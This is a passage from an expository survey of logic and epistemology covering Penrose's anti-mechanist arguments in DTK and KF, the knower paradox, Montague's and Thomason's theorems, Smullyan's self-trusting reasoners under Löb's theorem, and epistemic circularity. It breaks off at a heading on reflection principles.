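Koellner tested the argument in DTK, a consistent system that extends the theory of truth from Feferman's *Axioms for Determinateness and Truth* (2008). In Feferman's theory, a sentence is determinate if either it or its negation is true. For determinate sentences, "P" is true exactly when P. All arithmetical sentences are determinate, but the liar sentence is not.

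DTK adds K to this theory. *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System* (Corradini and Galvan, 2024) sets out the main rules. Whatever the mind can prove is true. If DTK proves P, we may conclude that the mind can prove P too, but only if DTK also proves that P is determinate, a condition that blocks the paradoxes.

DTK proves Gödel's disjunction for arithmetical sentences. But Koellner shows that if DTK's arithmetical theorems are true, it can neither prove nor refute either side of the disjunction. Strengthening the principles for K does not change this, and Koellner gives reasons to expect the same of any plausible alternative theory of truth.

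Penrose's argument is invalid in DTK. "I am F" compares K and F on every sentence, including indeterminate ones, and is itself indeterminate. We therefore cannot move from "I am F" to "it is true that I am F" at line 2. We also cannot conclude at line 5 that the mind can prove "if I am F, then G⁺", even if we have just proved it ourselves.

Corradini and Galvan (2022), in *Analysis of Penrose’s Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, try to repair both steps by taking "I am F" to mean only that F and I agree about arithmetic. This statement is determinate, and it no longer leads to a contradiction, because F may agree with me about arithmetic yet fail to prove a statement about what I can prove. They conclude that if some F matches the mind on arithmetic, the mind still knows at least one truth outside arithmetic that F does not prove.

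Corradini and Galvan acknowledge that this does not refute mechanism as a claim about arithmetic. The repair also seems to leave a gap at line 2, because F's arithmetical theorems could all match mine while some of its theorems about what I can prove are false. F⁺ might then be inconsistent.

In the 2024 note, Corradini and Galvan add that a machine might surpass the mind in arithmetic, but that people could then never know it was consistent. Their proof assumes that a consistent system proves only true arithmetical sentences. S is again a counterexample. It proves the false sentence ¬Con(PA), which a mind that proves only truths cannot prove, yet anyone who can prove Con(PA) can also prove that S is consistent. Their conclusion does hold for Π1 sentences, because a consistent system proves no false ones. If F proves a Π1 sentence that the idealised mind cannot prove, the mind cannot prove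 Con(F).

### Stern's proof from the liar sentence

Stern (2018), in *Proving that the Mind is Not a Machine?*, gets a different result by using a different theory of truth. The theory is Kripke–Feferman truth (KF), Feferman's axioms for an account of truth by the American philosopher Saul Kripke. The proof needs only two of KF's principles: if "P or Q" is true, then "P" is true or "Q" is true; and if "P" is true, then P. Stern adds the principle that everything the mind can prove is true, and the resulting theory is consistent.

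Stern also assumes that F contains every truth of classical logic, whatever its other axioms are. Now suppose that I am F, and let λ again be the liar sentence.

1. F proves "λ or not λ", because this is a truth of classical logic.
2. I can therefore prove "λ or not λ", so it is true.
3. So either "λ" is true or "not λ" is true.
4. In both cases, not λ. If "λ" is true, this follows from the construction of λ. If "not λ" is true, it follows from the principle that what is true holds.
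5. Since not λ, "λ" is true by the construction of λ, and so λ. This contradicts line 4.

So I am not F. The proof is short, and it is valid given its assumptions. It doesn't use Gödel's theorem or any claim that I can recognise my own Gödel sentence.

The proof also never uses the fact that a program can list the theorems of F. It shows that K does not contain every truth of classical logic, because the mind cannot prove "λ or not λ". This would equally rule out a non-computable mind that accepted all of classical logic, so the proof does not identify anything that minds can do and machines cannot. Nor would it rule out a machine whose output left out "λ or not λ". Stern notes that Koellner uses a broader definition of mechanism, on which F can be any set of sentences that a program can list, and line 1 then fails. The proof doesn't affect mechanism about arithmetic either, because λ is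 not an arithmetical sentence. If K consists of the theorems of PA, everything the mind can prove is true, and a machine can list all of it.

Stern also distrusts the proof because KF uses classical logic but does not count every classical truth as true. For example, it proves both "λ or not λ" and that this sentence is not true. So some of KF's theorems are not true by its own standards, whereas the debate about minds and machines normally assumes that proofs establish truths. *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* calls this feature pathological and finds no intuitive reasoning behind the proof that doesn't rely on it. Stern suspects that any proof that starts by supposing "I am F" and uses classical logic throughout must exploit a similar mismatch.

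The mismatch also affects the conclusion. KF with Stern's additional principle proves that the mind is not a machine, but it cannot prove that this statement is *true*. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, who defends KF, has proposed rules under which people may assert and believe some sentences that are not true. Stern explains that under these rules we may believe that the mind is not a machine, provided we do not also believe that this statement is true.

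So far, solving the paradoxes has not produced the clear proof that Gödel hoped for. Feferman's theory of determinateness and KF both deal with the liar sentence consistently. But DTK, which is built on Feferman's theory, leaves the matter undecided, and Stern's proof in KF depends on the feature that makes KF hard to trust. Another response is that logicians do not yet understand absolute provability well enough to settle its axioms. Bo Mou (2023), in *关于心灵、机器与真理的模态论证*, a paper on modal arguments about minds, machines and truth, discusses Stern's proof and holds that nobody can grasp what absolute provability means without a science of consciousness. Stern doubts that anything both interesting and coherent can be said about absolute provability, and suggests that opponents of mechanism look for an argument that does not rely on Gödel's theorems.

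## The knower paradox: why knowledge of one's own reliability leads to contradiction

The premises of Penrose's second argument contradict one another even without any assumption about machines. The American philosophers David Kaplan and Richard Montague had already derived a simpler contradiction in 1960, from three principles about knowledge that most people would readily accept. Logicians call this contradiction the knower paradox.

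The knower paradox grew out of a puzzle about school tests. A teacher announces a surprise test for next week. A student reasons that it can't take place on the last possible day, because by the evening before everyone would know it was coming. The same reasoning then rules out the day before, and so on back to the first day. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* points out that, according to common sense, teachers can give surprise tests even after announcing them. Jerzak (2017) explains in *Non-Classical Knowledge* that the paradox arises if we take the announcement to be partly about itself, so that it means that either there will be a test the students don't foresee or they cannot know this very announcement. If we remove the part about the test, only the claim that the students cannot know this very announcement remains.

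### The derivation

Let K(P) mean that a certain reasoner knows the sentence P. Here K is a property of P's code number, so the diagonal lemma applies to it and supplies a sentence D for which

D ↔ K(¬D).

In words, D is "the reasoner knows the negation of this sentence". The three principles are:

- **Reliability.** K(P) → P. The reasoner knows only truths.
- **Known reliability.** K(K(P) → P). The reasoner knows each instance of Reliability.
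- **Closure.** If the reasoner knows P, and Q follows from P by logic and arithmetic, then the reasoner knows Q.

De Vos, Verbrugge and Kooi (2023), in *Solutions to the Knower Paradox in the Light of Haack’s Criteria*, set out the derivation in fourteen lines. It can be shortened to eight:

1. D ↔ K(¬D) (the diagonal lemma)
2. K(¬D) → ¬D (Reliability)
3. D → ¬D (lines 1 and 2)
4. ¬D (line 3, since a sentence that implies its own negation is false)
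5. ¬D follows from "K(¬D) → ¬D" by logic and arithmetic (lines 1 to 4)
6. K(K(¬D) → ¬D) (Known reliability: **this is where the reasoner's knowledge of its own reliability comes in**)
7. K(¬D) (lines 5 and 6, and Closure)
8. D (lines 1 and 7)

Lines 4 and 8 contradict each other.

The first four lines show, without contradiction, that D is false and therefore that ¬D is a truth the reasoner doesn't know. The contradiction arises when the reasoner goes through the same proof. It can do the logic and the arithmetic, so the only thing it might lack is the premise at line 2, a statement about its own reliability, which line 6 provides.

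Line 6 requires very little self-trust, since it concerns a single sentence. We can also read the derivation as a proof that any reasoner who satisfies Reliability and Closure doesn't know at least this one instance of its own reliability. The proof doesn't assume that the reasoner is a machine, or that its time or memory is limited. In *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower*, Grim uses it to argue that the idea of an omniscient being is incoherent.

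### Montague's theorem and its counterpart for belief

In 1963 Montague proved a more general theorem, which Gorbow (2025), in *A Genuinely Untyped Explanation of Common Belief and Knowledge*, states alongside the original paradox. Take any theory that contains basic arithmetic, and any property K that its language can express. The theory is inconsistent if it meets two conditions:

- It proves K(P) → P for every sentence P.
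- Whenever it proves P, it also proves K(P).

By the first condition, the theory can carry out lines 1 to 4 and prove ¬D. By the second condition, it then proves K(¬D), which is equivalent to D, so it contradicts itself. The second condition partly replaces the separate premises Closure and Known reliability. Since the theory proves K(P) → P, it must also prove K(K(P) → P), which is Known reliability. Alexander and Pedersen (2023), in *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic*, warn that Known reliability can enter any logic with such a rule unnoticed.

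Beliefs can be false, so a paradox about belief cannot start from Reliability. In 1980 the American philosopher Richmond Thomason found one that doesn't need it. Let B(P) mean that the reasoner believes P. Suppose the reasoner believes basic arithmetic and the truths of logic, accepts whatever follows from its beliefs by modus ponens, and believes that it believes P whenever it does. Suppose also that for every P it believes "if I believe P, then P". Thomason proved that this reasoner believes every sentence. One way to show this uses a sentence N that is equivalent to ¬B(N), "the reasoner does not believe this sentence":

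1. The reasoner believes N ↔ ¬B(N), because arithmetic proves it.
2. It believes B(N) → N, because it trusts itself.
3. It therefore believes ¬B(N), because by lines 1 and 2, B(N) would imply both N and ¬N.
4. It therefore believes N (lines 1 and 3).
5. It therefore believes B(N), because it is aware of its own beliefs.
6. Its beliefs at lines 3 and 5 contradict each other, so it believes everything.

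Unlike the knower paradox, this doesn't force us into a contradiction. We have only described a reasoner whose beliefs are useless.

The contradiction arises even if the reasoner believes only that its beliefs are consistent, as Chalmers's objection to Penrose showed. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives the same result, and Schwarz argues in *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox* that it doesn't depend on the reasoner being a machine. If a program can list the reasoner's beliefs, Löb's theorem applies to whatever follows from them in PA. Schwarz thinks it is also enough for the reasoner to be aware of what it believes.

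### Why provability escapes the contradiction

Suppose we replace "the reasoner knows P" with "F proves P", where F is a sound formal system. D is now equivalent to □¬D, so ¬D is equivalent to the statement that F doesn't prove ¬D. This makes ¬D a Gödel sentence of F, which is true but not provable in F.

Reliability holds because F is sound, and Closure holds because F contains logic and arithmetic. Known reliability fails because, by Löb's theorem, F proves □¬D → ¬D only if it proves ¬D. The derivation therefore stops at line 5. Provability in F leads to no contradiction because F doesn't prove its own reflection principle.

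We can't so easily say the same about knowledge. It seems to be part of the meaning of "know" that nobody knows a falsehood, and anyone who understands the word can apparently know this. Almost all proposed solutions keep Reliability and give up something else. They differ in how much they preserve of the ordinary remark "what I know is true", which is a general claim that the speaker would normally claim to know.

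### Giving up closure

Maitzen argued in *The knower paradox and epistemic closure* (1998) that the paradox refutes even the most widely accepted closure principles. This conclusion is difficult to accept. If you know P and correctly deduce Q from P alone, it is hard to see what could keep you from knowing Q. Jerzak points out that the paradox needs only one premise, so it doesn't involve a common reason for doubting closure, which is that small risks of error add up when a conclusion depends on many premises.

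Giving up Closure may not be enough to avoid the contradiction. *The Paradox of the Knower without Epistemic Closure* (Cross 2001) presents a version that doesn't use it. Let K′(P) mean that P follows from something the reasoner knows. K′ obeys Closure by definition, whether or not K does, because if P follows from something the reasoner knows, so does anything that follows from P. The contradiction therefore returns if K′ satisfies the other two principles. In 2004 Gabriel Uzquiano questioned Cross's argument and suggested that Closure might be responsible for the contradiction after all.

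Someone who gives up Closure can still know that what they know is true. But if Cross's other assumptions hold, they can't know the same of everything that follows from what they know. This would be a serious loss for mathematicians, who rely on deducing theorems from axioms.

### Reliability without knowledge of it

We could instead keep Reliability and Closure and give up only Known reliability. Alexander and Pedersen prove that the remaining assumptions are consistent. Their reasoner knows exactly what follows from a list of axioms that includes the equivalence of D and K(¬D) but not Reliability. Without Reliability, ¬D doesn't follow, so the reasoner doesn't know it. D is therefore false, and all the reasoner's axioms are true. Reliability is then true, but the reasoner doesn't know it. Alexander used the same method to construct the machine that knows its own code.

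Alexander and Pedersen prove that the paradox does not return if we give the reasoner further principles about knowledge, as long as those principles would stay true however much more the reasoner came to know. A variant of their proof shows the same for the principle that whoever knows P also knows that they know it.

Such a reasoner still has some self-trust. If it knows P, it can deduce "if I know P, then P", since that conditional follows from P. It can therefore vouch for each thing it knows, but not for its knowledge in general. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* describes this as a more modest notion of knowledge, suited to a human-like agent, but pursues a different solution that prevents the derivation of Löb's theorem.

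Another approach restricts the step from proving P to concluding K(P). Myhill allowed this step only when P is a sentence of arithmetic. In *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012), whether the step is allowed depends on which axioms the proof of P uses. The paper also describes a paradox that still arises under Myhill's restriction but not under its own.

These restrictions avoid the contradiction, but they don't explain why a reasoner should be unable to know its own reliability. The philosopher Paul Égré looked for an explanation in provability, drawing on several systems that logicians had developed. In one, due to Robert Solovay, knowledge corresponds to provability in PA. The system contains □P → P for every P, but we may not infer □(□P → P). This is the position of a mathematician who trusts PA and adds its reflection principle from outside. Löb's theorem gives a reason, independent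 of the paradox, to reject Known reliability for provability. De Vos and colleagues point out that this is directly a reason to reject it for knowledge only if we interpret knowledge as provability.

But knowledge isn't provability in PA, as de Vos and colleagues acknowledge. Mathematicians know that the Gödel sentence of PA is true, although PA doesn't prove it. A statement can also be provable in PA before anyone knows it. Eugène Catalan conjectured in 1844 that 8 and 9 are the only consecutive whole-number powers. PA can probably prove this, but nobody knew it was true until Preda Mihăilescu proved it in 2002. The mathematician in Solovay's system can say "what PA proves is true", but that covers only part of what the mathematician knows.

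The logician Sergei Artemov's Logic of Proofs replaces "P is provable" with t:P, which means that t is a proof of P. For each particular t and P, F proves t:P → P. If t is a proof of P, then F proves P, and the conditional follows. If t is not a proof of P, F proves that it is not, and the conditional follows trivially. But for some P, F cannot prove that if *some* t is a proof of P, then P.

In *The Paradox of the Knower revisited*, Dean and Kurokawa reconstruct the paradox using an extension of this logic. They ask whether it concerns a "thin" notion of knowledge, separate from evidence and justification, or a "thick" one that resembles mathematical proof. On the thick reading, Known reliability means there is a proof that all proofs of P, possibly including itself, guarantee P. This is much less obvious than the truism that nobody knows a falsehood. Someone who accepts this reading can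 vouch for any proof in front of them, but not for every proof they might ever give.

### Levels of knowledge

In 1983 the philosopher C. Anthony Anderson proposed dividing knowledge into levels K₀, K₁, K₂ and so on. Reliability holds at every level, but the reasoner knows only at level 1 that its level-0 knowledge is true, only at level 2 that its level-1 knowledge is true, and so on. If D is the sentence equivalent to K₀(¬D), line 7 of the derivation now yields K₁(¬D). This doesn't imply K₀(¬D), so line 8 no longer follows. Anderson's idea is that when we understand why we cannot know something at one level, we come to know it at the next.

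According to de Vos and colleagues, Poggiolesi objects in *Three solutions to the knower paradox* that there is no reason to change the notion of proof on which knowledge rests. They reply that mathematics has natural examples of such changes, such as moving from PA to PA with Con(PA), then to that system with its own consistency statement, and so on. But they complain that the system has infinitely many levels, while Anderson's reasoning involves only two kinds of proof. They therefore prefer Solovay's system, which has only one level. Gorbow adds that the levels get in the way of useful self-reference, such as in a definition of common knowledge, where everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

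At each level, a person can say that what they knew at the previous level is true, but they can't know at any level that everything they know across all levels is true. If they could, the original contradiction would return, with K(P) now meaning "the person knows P at some level".

### Knowledge as an operator

Montague's theorem applies to knowledge treated as a property of code numbers. Most logicians have responded by treating "know" as an operator instead, a symbol placed directly before a sentence, like K in epistemic arithmetic. The diagonal lemma then doesn't supply D, so epistemic arithmetic can consistently contain K(KP → P) for every P. The idealised mind can therefore know that it is reliable about each sentence, including those it has not proved.

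The operator can't express general claims about what someone knows. Jerzak's example is "Anything that Sally knows, John knows too." An operator needs a particular sentence after it, and this claim doesn't provide one. "What I know is true" has the same problem. Epistemic arithmetic contains infinitely many instances of it, one for each sentence, but no single sentence that states them all.

Using operators is not enough to avoid the paradox either, as Grim argues in *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower*. The paradox returns if we add a self-referential sentence through a special axiom, and Alexander and Pedersen state it in this form. In *A new modal liar*, Parent (2016) argues that a similar paradox arises for operators even without the rule that lets us conclude KP from a proof of P. Parent also reports Dean's objection that Montague's original argument uses this rule in a contentious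 way.

Gorbow discusses a compromise, going back to Kripke, that combines an operator for knowledge with a truth predicate. We write "I know that x is true" instead of "I know x", which lets us state the general claim that for every sentence x, if I know that x is true, then x is true. We still have to solve the paradoxes, but only for truth.

### Knowledge and the liar paradox

The contradiction may come from the concept of truth rather than from knowledge. A reader commenting on Schwarz's article replaces "the reasoner knows P" with a condition that doesn't involve knowledge, such as "P is true and the sky is blue". This condition satisfies Reliability, so lines 1 to 4 prove ¬D. It follows that "¬D is true and the sky is blue" is false. But ¬D is true, since we have just proved it, so the sky is not blue. This absurd argument uses only the ordinary assumption that a sentence is true exactly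 when what it states holds. Schwarz agrees that this makes paradoxes about knowledge unsurprising, and is more interested in paradoxes about belief, which doesn't imply truth. Schwarz concludes that our concepts of mathematical knowledge and belief are subtly inconsistent, so no serious philosophical argument should depend on them.

Jerzak keeps all three principles and changes the logic. Sentences can have the value 1, 0 or ½, and paradoxical ones such as the liar have the value ½. A sentence that leads to a contradiction might therefore have the value ½, so we can't conclude that it is false, and this blocks line 4. Classical reasoning is still valid when every sentence involved has the value 0 or 1. A person who accepts this logic can say "what I know is true" and also know it, but must give up proof by contradiction as a general method. Jerzak finds this plausible for everyday talk about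 knowledge. For mathematical knowledge, Jerzak thinks it depends on unresolved questions about what idealised people could prove, including Gödel's disjunction.

Gorbow keeps classical logic and states Reliability with a truth predicate, as Koellner and Stern did in discussing Penrose's argument. In Gorbow's theory, KT, Reliability is a single sentence: for every sentence s, if an agent knows s, then s is true. KT proves this sentence and proves that every agent knows it. KT avoids the contradiction because it doesn't prove, for every P, that if "P" is true then P. From K(¬D) we can infer that ¬D is true, but not ¬D itself. For many other sentences, KT does allow the inference from "P" is true to P.

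Of the solutions that keep classical logic and a single notion of knowledge closed under deduction, this one comes closest to the ordinary remark. The agent can state in general that what it knows is true, and it knows this. But the theory of truth is ω-inconsistent, which means that for some property, it proves of each whole number separately that the number has the property, and also proves that not all numbers have it. The theory therefore cannot be true of the ordinary whole numbers alone. Gorbow defends it on the grounds that any single proof uses only finitely many axioms, and these can all be true of the ordinary numbers under a suitable interpretation of "true" and "know". KT's purely arithmetical theorems are therefore true.

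KT also limits what agents can know about themselves. It becomes inconsistent if we add that whenever an agent knows P, it knows that it knows P, although a reworded version of this principle is safe. Agents know each theorem of KT, but we can't add an axiom stating that they know all of them. If we did, KT would prove its own consistency, because if KT proved 0 = 1, the agents would know that 0 = 1, and since what they know is true, 0 would equal 1. By Gödel's second theorem, KT would then be inconsistent. Carlson's machine was similarly restricted, since it could know that it was sound only because it didn't know which program it was.

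## Whether Löb's theorem applies to people who trust their own reasoning

To trust their own reasoning, a person needs only to believe, not know, that its conclusions are true. Thomason's theorem shows that even this belief makes an idealised reasoner's beliefs inconsistent. Whether this is a problem for people depends on how closely they resemble that reasoner and on how much they claim when they say they trust themselves.

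### Smullyan's reasoners

The American logician Raymond Smullyan translated Löb's theorem from proofs into beliefs, first in a conference paper, *Logicians Who Reason about Themselves* (1986), and then in a book of puzzles, *Forever Undecided* (1987). Let B(P) mean that a reasoner believes P now or will believe it at some time. Smullyan's main character, a "reasoner of type 4", meets four conditions:

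- It believes every truth of propositional logic, and if it believes P and "if P then Q", it believes Q.
- It knows that it reasons by modus ponens in this way.
- Whenever it believes P, it believes that it believes P.
- It knows that it is aware of its beliefs in this way.

The last three conditions correspond to D2, D1 and D3, the derivability conditions in Löb's theorem. Smullyan didn't need a type 5, because a type 4 reasoner already knows that it is type 4.

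Now let L be the sentence "If I ever believe this sentence, then P." The reasoner believes that L holds exactly when what it states holds, that is, L ↔ (B(L) → P). Suppose it also trusts itself about P, so that it believes B(P) → P. It can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose I come to believe L. Then I will also believe "if I believe L, then P", which is equivalent to L.
2. I will also be aware that I believe L.
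3. I will therefore believe P. So if I ever believe L, I will believe P.
4. If I ever believe P, then P is true. (**This is where the reasoner trusts itself.**)
5. So if I ever believe L, then P is true. (lines 3 and 4)
6. This is what L states, so L is true.
7. I now believe L, so P is true. (lines 5 and 6)

Smullyan illustrates this with a traveller who has rheumatism and is considering a visit to some mineral baths. The traveller's doctor says the cure is largely psychological and will work if the traveller believes it will. The baths are on an island where each inhabitant is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or someone who always lies. One of them tells the traveller, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, then the cure will work." This statement serves as L, so the traveller ends up believing that the cure will work, and it does if the doctor was right.

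The argument works whatever the reason for accepting line 4. The traveller accepts it because belief can relieve rheumatism. A mathematician might accept it about Goldbach's conjecture out of confidence in their own methods, and would then come to believe the conjecture without learning anything about even numbers. If they also trusted themselves about the conjecture's negation, they would come to believe that too. So a type 4 reasoner becomes inconsistent if it trusts itself about both answers to a single open question and has a sentence like L for each.

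Smullyan calls a reasoner "conceited" if it believes B(P) → P for every P, and "modest" if it believes B(P) → P only when it believes P. In these terms, Löb's theorem states that every type 4 reasoner with a sentence like L for each P is modest, and such a reasoner can know that it is modest.

Modesty in this sense is not much like the human virtue, since a consistent modest reasoner cannot believe, of any P, that it will never believe P. An inconsistent reasoner believes everything, so "I will never believe P" implies "I am consistent". A consistent modest reasoner cannot believe that it is consistent, just as a consistent F cannot prove Con(F). The book's title comes from Smullyan's related proof that a consistent, modest type 4 reasoner can never decide whether it is consistent, provided it is never wrong when it believes that it believes something.

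### Do people meet the conditions?

Most people would say that they will never believe 0 = 1, and saying so seems to do them no harm. Either their beliefs are inconsistent, as some of Lucas's critics suspected, or they don't meet all the conditions of Löb's theorem.

People don't believe all the consequences of their beliefs. Smullyan calls the assumption that they do highly idealised and notes that it requires something like immortality. But the argument above has only seven lines, and anyone who has followed it has already done the necessary logic. Limits on time and memory don't, in general, prevent Löb's theorem from applying either. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) considers a program that cooperates in a game only if it finds a proof, no longer than k, that its opponent will cooperate. When the program plays against a copy of itself, each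 copy cooperates only if its own search succeeds, so it isn't obvious that such a proof exists. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which Andrew Critch published in 2019, shows that both searches succeed whenever k is large enough.

People can also change their minds, which Smullyan's reasoners never do. Someone who reached an absurd conclusion by line 7 would reject a premise, most likely line 4. Löb's theorem therefore shows that people who trust themselves can't keep all the premises once they have thought them through, not that they will end up believing everything. The limit also applies to people who never think the premises through, but they don't notice it.

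Awareness of one's own beliefs is a more promising condition to give up, since people often don't know what they believe. Smullyan worked out what happens when less self-aware reasoners believe N ↔ ¬B(N), as in the proof of Thomason's theorem, where N is again the sentence "I will never believe this sentence".

| What the reasoner can do | What it believes about itself | What happens to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
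| Apply propositional logic to its beliefs | All my beliefs are true | It believes N, and also believes that it doesn't believe N |
| Also, on believing "if P then Q", believe "if I ever believe P, I will believe Q" | I will never believe something while believing that I don't | It does exactly that |
| Know that it uses modus ponens, and be aware of each of its beliefs | I will never believe something while believing that I don't | It believes a contradiction |
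| Also know that it is aware of its beliefs (type 4) | My beliefs are consistent | It believes a contradiction |

A more self-aware reasoner needs less self-trust to fall into contradiction. Without self-awareness, a conceited reasoner can avoid contradicting itself, but it still acquires a false belief about its own mind. Smullyan doubts that a person could be in this state, because someone who has just concluded N would have to remain convinced that they don't believe it.

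*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* nevertheless builds on this idea. In the logics that philosophers and computer scientists most often use for belief, agents are aware of their beliefs, and it is a theorem that their beliefs are consistent. These logics become inconsistent if the agents can also consider sentences like L. The paper proposes two logics in which an agent can believe P without believing that it believes P. In one, an agent believes P only if it doesn't believe that it doesn't know P. The other requires only that the agent doesn't *know* that it doesn't know P. The agents in both logics seem closer to real people, who lack perfect insight into their own minds.

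The two logics block the derivation of Löb's theorem, but they don't block the knower paradox, because their principles for knowledge meet both conditions of Montague's theorem. In the logic with the stronger condition, agents never believe something while believing that they don't believe it, and they believe this about themselves. Adding the sentence N to this logic also produces a contradiction, as we would expect from Smullyan's results.

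Whether a program could list a person's beliefs doesn't settle whether that person can trust their own reasoning. None of the seven lines of the proof refers to a program. McCullough's reasoner faces the same limit even though it is non-computable, while Carlson's machine can know that it is sound.

Giving up self-reference removes the problem. Smullyan advises visitors to the island to stop believing that every inhabitant is either a knight or a knave if one tells them "You will never believe that I am a knight". We could similarly refuse to accept that L means anything. *Dynamic Logic of Trust-Based Beliefs* (2025) shows how much self-trust this allows. The language of its logic has no way to construct a sentence like L, and its axioms are sound. By one of these axioms, agents believe that the beliefs they base on the data they trust are true.

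Smullyan notes that mathematical systems don't have this option. People may not have it either, if they think of their beliefs as sentences. Imagine a mathematician who writes every result they accept in a notebook, and let B apply to the code numbers of the sentences that ever appear there. The equivalence L ↔ (B(L) → P) then follows from the diagonal lemma, so the mathematician can't reject it without rejecting elementary arithmetic. Treating belief as an operator doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Perlis (1986), in *Self-Reference, Knowledge, Belief, and Modality*, argues that operators are no safer than properties of sentences once the language has another source of self-reference.

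Perlis (1988) suggests in *Languages with Self-Reference II* that an intelligent reasoner needs self-reference to represent the fact that it has a false belief. The belief "One of my beliefs is false" is about all of the reasoner's beliefs, including itself. Someone who gives up self-reference may therefore be unable to consider in general terms whether their beliefs are true.

The remaining condition is that belief is all or nothing. People are surer of some conclusions than of others. Someone might be only 99 per cent confident that if they come to believe P, then P is true. They haven't accepted line 4 outright, so Löb's theorem, as it stands, doesn't apply to them. Reasoning with degrees of confidence is at least as good as reasoning with all-or-nothing beliefs, and for most subjects it is better. But sentences about one's own degrees of confidence can also be self-referential, and showing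 which assumptions about them are consistent requires a formal theory of probabilistic self-trust.

### What people mean by trusting themselves

Most of what we ordinarily call self-trust requires much less than believing B(P) → P for every P.

People may rely on their reasoning without holding any view about whether it is reliable. A student who infers Q from P and "if P then Q" uses modus ponens without needing an opinion about it. PA likewise has rules of inference but no axiom stating that they are reliable. Löb's theorem restricts what a reasoner can *accept about* its reasoning, so it doesn't apply to someone who accepts nothing about their own reasoning.

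People may also trust each conclusion as they reach it. Smullyan points out that believing B(P) → P is not immodest once one believes P. A mathematician can do this for every theorem they prove, as long as they don't vouch for theorems they haven't yet proved.

Someone may think that most of their conclusions, including future ones, are right. But "at least 99 per cent of what I conclude is true" doesn't imply B(P) → P for any particular P, because P might be one of the exceptions. Planning usually requires only this weaker trust. An engineer who intends to order steel tomorrow based on tonight's calculation only needs to think the calculation is very likely to be right.

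Finally, someone may claim that *everything* their reasoning ever establishes is true. Löb's theorem applies directly only to this claim, which mathematicians rarely have reason to make. When they accept that PA is sound, they are vouching for a particular system that they can examine from outside, not for every argument that will ever convince them.

Ordinary experience also gives people a reason not to assume that all their beliefs are true. Suppose a book contains 300 independent claims, each 99 per cent likely to be true. The probability that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, and on average three are false. The author has excellent grounds for believing each claim, and also for believing that at least one is false. The philosopher David Makinson called this the paradox of the preface in 1965, because authors often apologise in a preface for any remaining errors.

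To be 99 per cent confident in the whole book, the author would have to reduce the risk of error in each claim from one in a hundred to about one in 30,000. The 5 per cent figure depends on the claims being independent. If they all came from one doubtful table and were right or wrong together, the book would have a 99 per cent chance of containing no errors.

Suppose that believing a statement means thinking it at least 95 per cent likely. The author then believes each of the 300 claims, and also believes that at least one of them is false, which is just over 95 per cent likely. These 301 beliefs can't all be true. A type 4 reasoner with the same beliefs would also believe that all 300 claims are true together, and so would contradict itself. The author doesn't believe this combined claim, because it is only 5 per cent likely. Anyone who keeps track of how small risks add up should be expected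 to reject some consequences of their beliefs in this way, and it isn't a mistake to do so.

The preface paradox gives fallible people a reason to deny that all their beliefs are true. Löb's theorem is more surprising because it would also apply to someone who never made a mistake. Smullyan shows that anyone who believes "at least one of my beliefs is false" is right, because if that belief were false, all their beliefs would be true, including that one. So someone whose beliefs are all true can't believe that one of them is false. If they also consider the sentence N, they can't believe that all their beliefs are true either.

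### Can anyone justify trusting their own faculties?

Even if Löb's theorem doesn't apply to a person, they might have no good reason to think their own reasoning is reliable. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought it ridiculous to use reason to show that reason is reliable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, he compared this to asking a man whether he is honest, since the man would say yes whether he was or not.

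Alston's *Epistemic Circularity* (1986) gives the standard modern account of the problem. To find out whether sight is reliable, we could collect a large sample of beliefs people formed by looking and count how many were true. Suppose one of them is that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. To check it, someone has to look out of the window, look at a photograph, or read an instrument, all of which rely on sight. Alston calls an argument of this kind epistemically circular, because we can't claim to have established its premises without assuming that sight is reliable. It isn't circular in the usual sense, since "sight is reliable" is not one of the premises.

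Alston calls a source of belief basic if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability has to be epistemically circular, meaning that it uses premises from that source. Perception, memory and deductive reasoning are plausible examples. Epistemic circularity and Löb's theorem are separate obstacles to self-trust. The theorem stops a consistent system from proving its own soundness. Reid objects that such a proof would be worthless anyway, and he is right, because an inconsistent system can always prove its own soundness.

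A track record doesn't help if the same source supplies both the beliefs and the checks. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel imagines Roxanne, a driver who believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. The gauge is reliable, but she doesn't know this. Each time she looks at it, she notes that it reads "full" and the tank is full, or that it reads "half" and the tank is half full. From this perfect record she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Vogel thinks it is obvious that she can't learn the gauge is reliable this way.

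A mathematician could compile the same kind of record by writing "I proved P, and P is true" for each of a million theorems, giving the proof as the evidence that P is true. The record would contain no failures even if the axioms were inconsistent. It would be better evidence if the mathematician had also checked the theorems another way, such as by computing particular cases.

Alston nevertheless thinks that epistemically circular arguments can justify their conclusions. On this view, if sight is reliable, we can have justified beliefs about goldfinches before we have any opinion about sight, and can then use those beliefs to show that sight is reliable. But, as Alston recognises, a crystal-ball gazer can argue the same way. If crystal balls are reliable, their record shows that they are, but that doesn't help us decide which sources to trust.

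We could avoid such easy knowledge by requiring people to know that a source is reliable before they can gain any knowledge from it. But to know that it is reliable, they would first have to know that some of its results are true, so they could never start. Philosophers since antiquity have called this the problem of the criterion. Some have replied that people know their faculties to be reliable without inferring it from anything, or that they are entitled to assume it without evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that both replies are problematic and that there seems to be no completely satisfactory solution.

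The problem is less serious for someone who only trusts each conclusion as they reach it. Battaly (2012), in *Sosa's reflective knowledge*, rejects the philosopher Ernest Sosa's view that this kind of circularity is harmless, and even a virtue, but argues that the circularity doesn't prevent us from being justified in our perceptual beliefs. If the same is true of deduction, a mathematician can be justified in believing a theorem without being able to justify the general claim that their reasoning is reliable.

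Circular arguments, however, don't help someone who already has a reason for doubt. If Roxanne hears that her model of fuel gauge often sticks, she can't reassure herself by looking at it again, and has to measure the fuel another way. Similarly, a mathematician who finds a contradiction in a set of axioms can't restore confidence in them by proving more theorems from them.

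## Reflection principles: what accepting a theory commits a mathematician to

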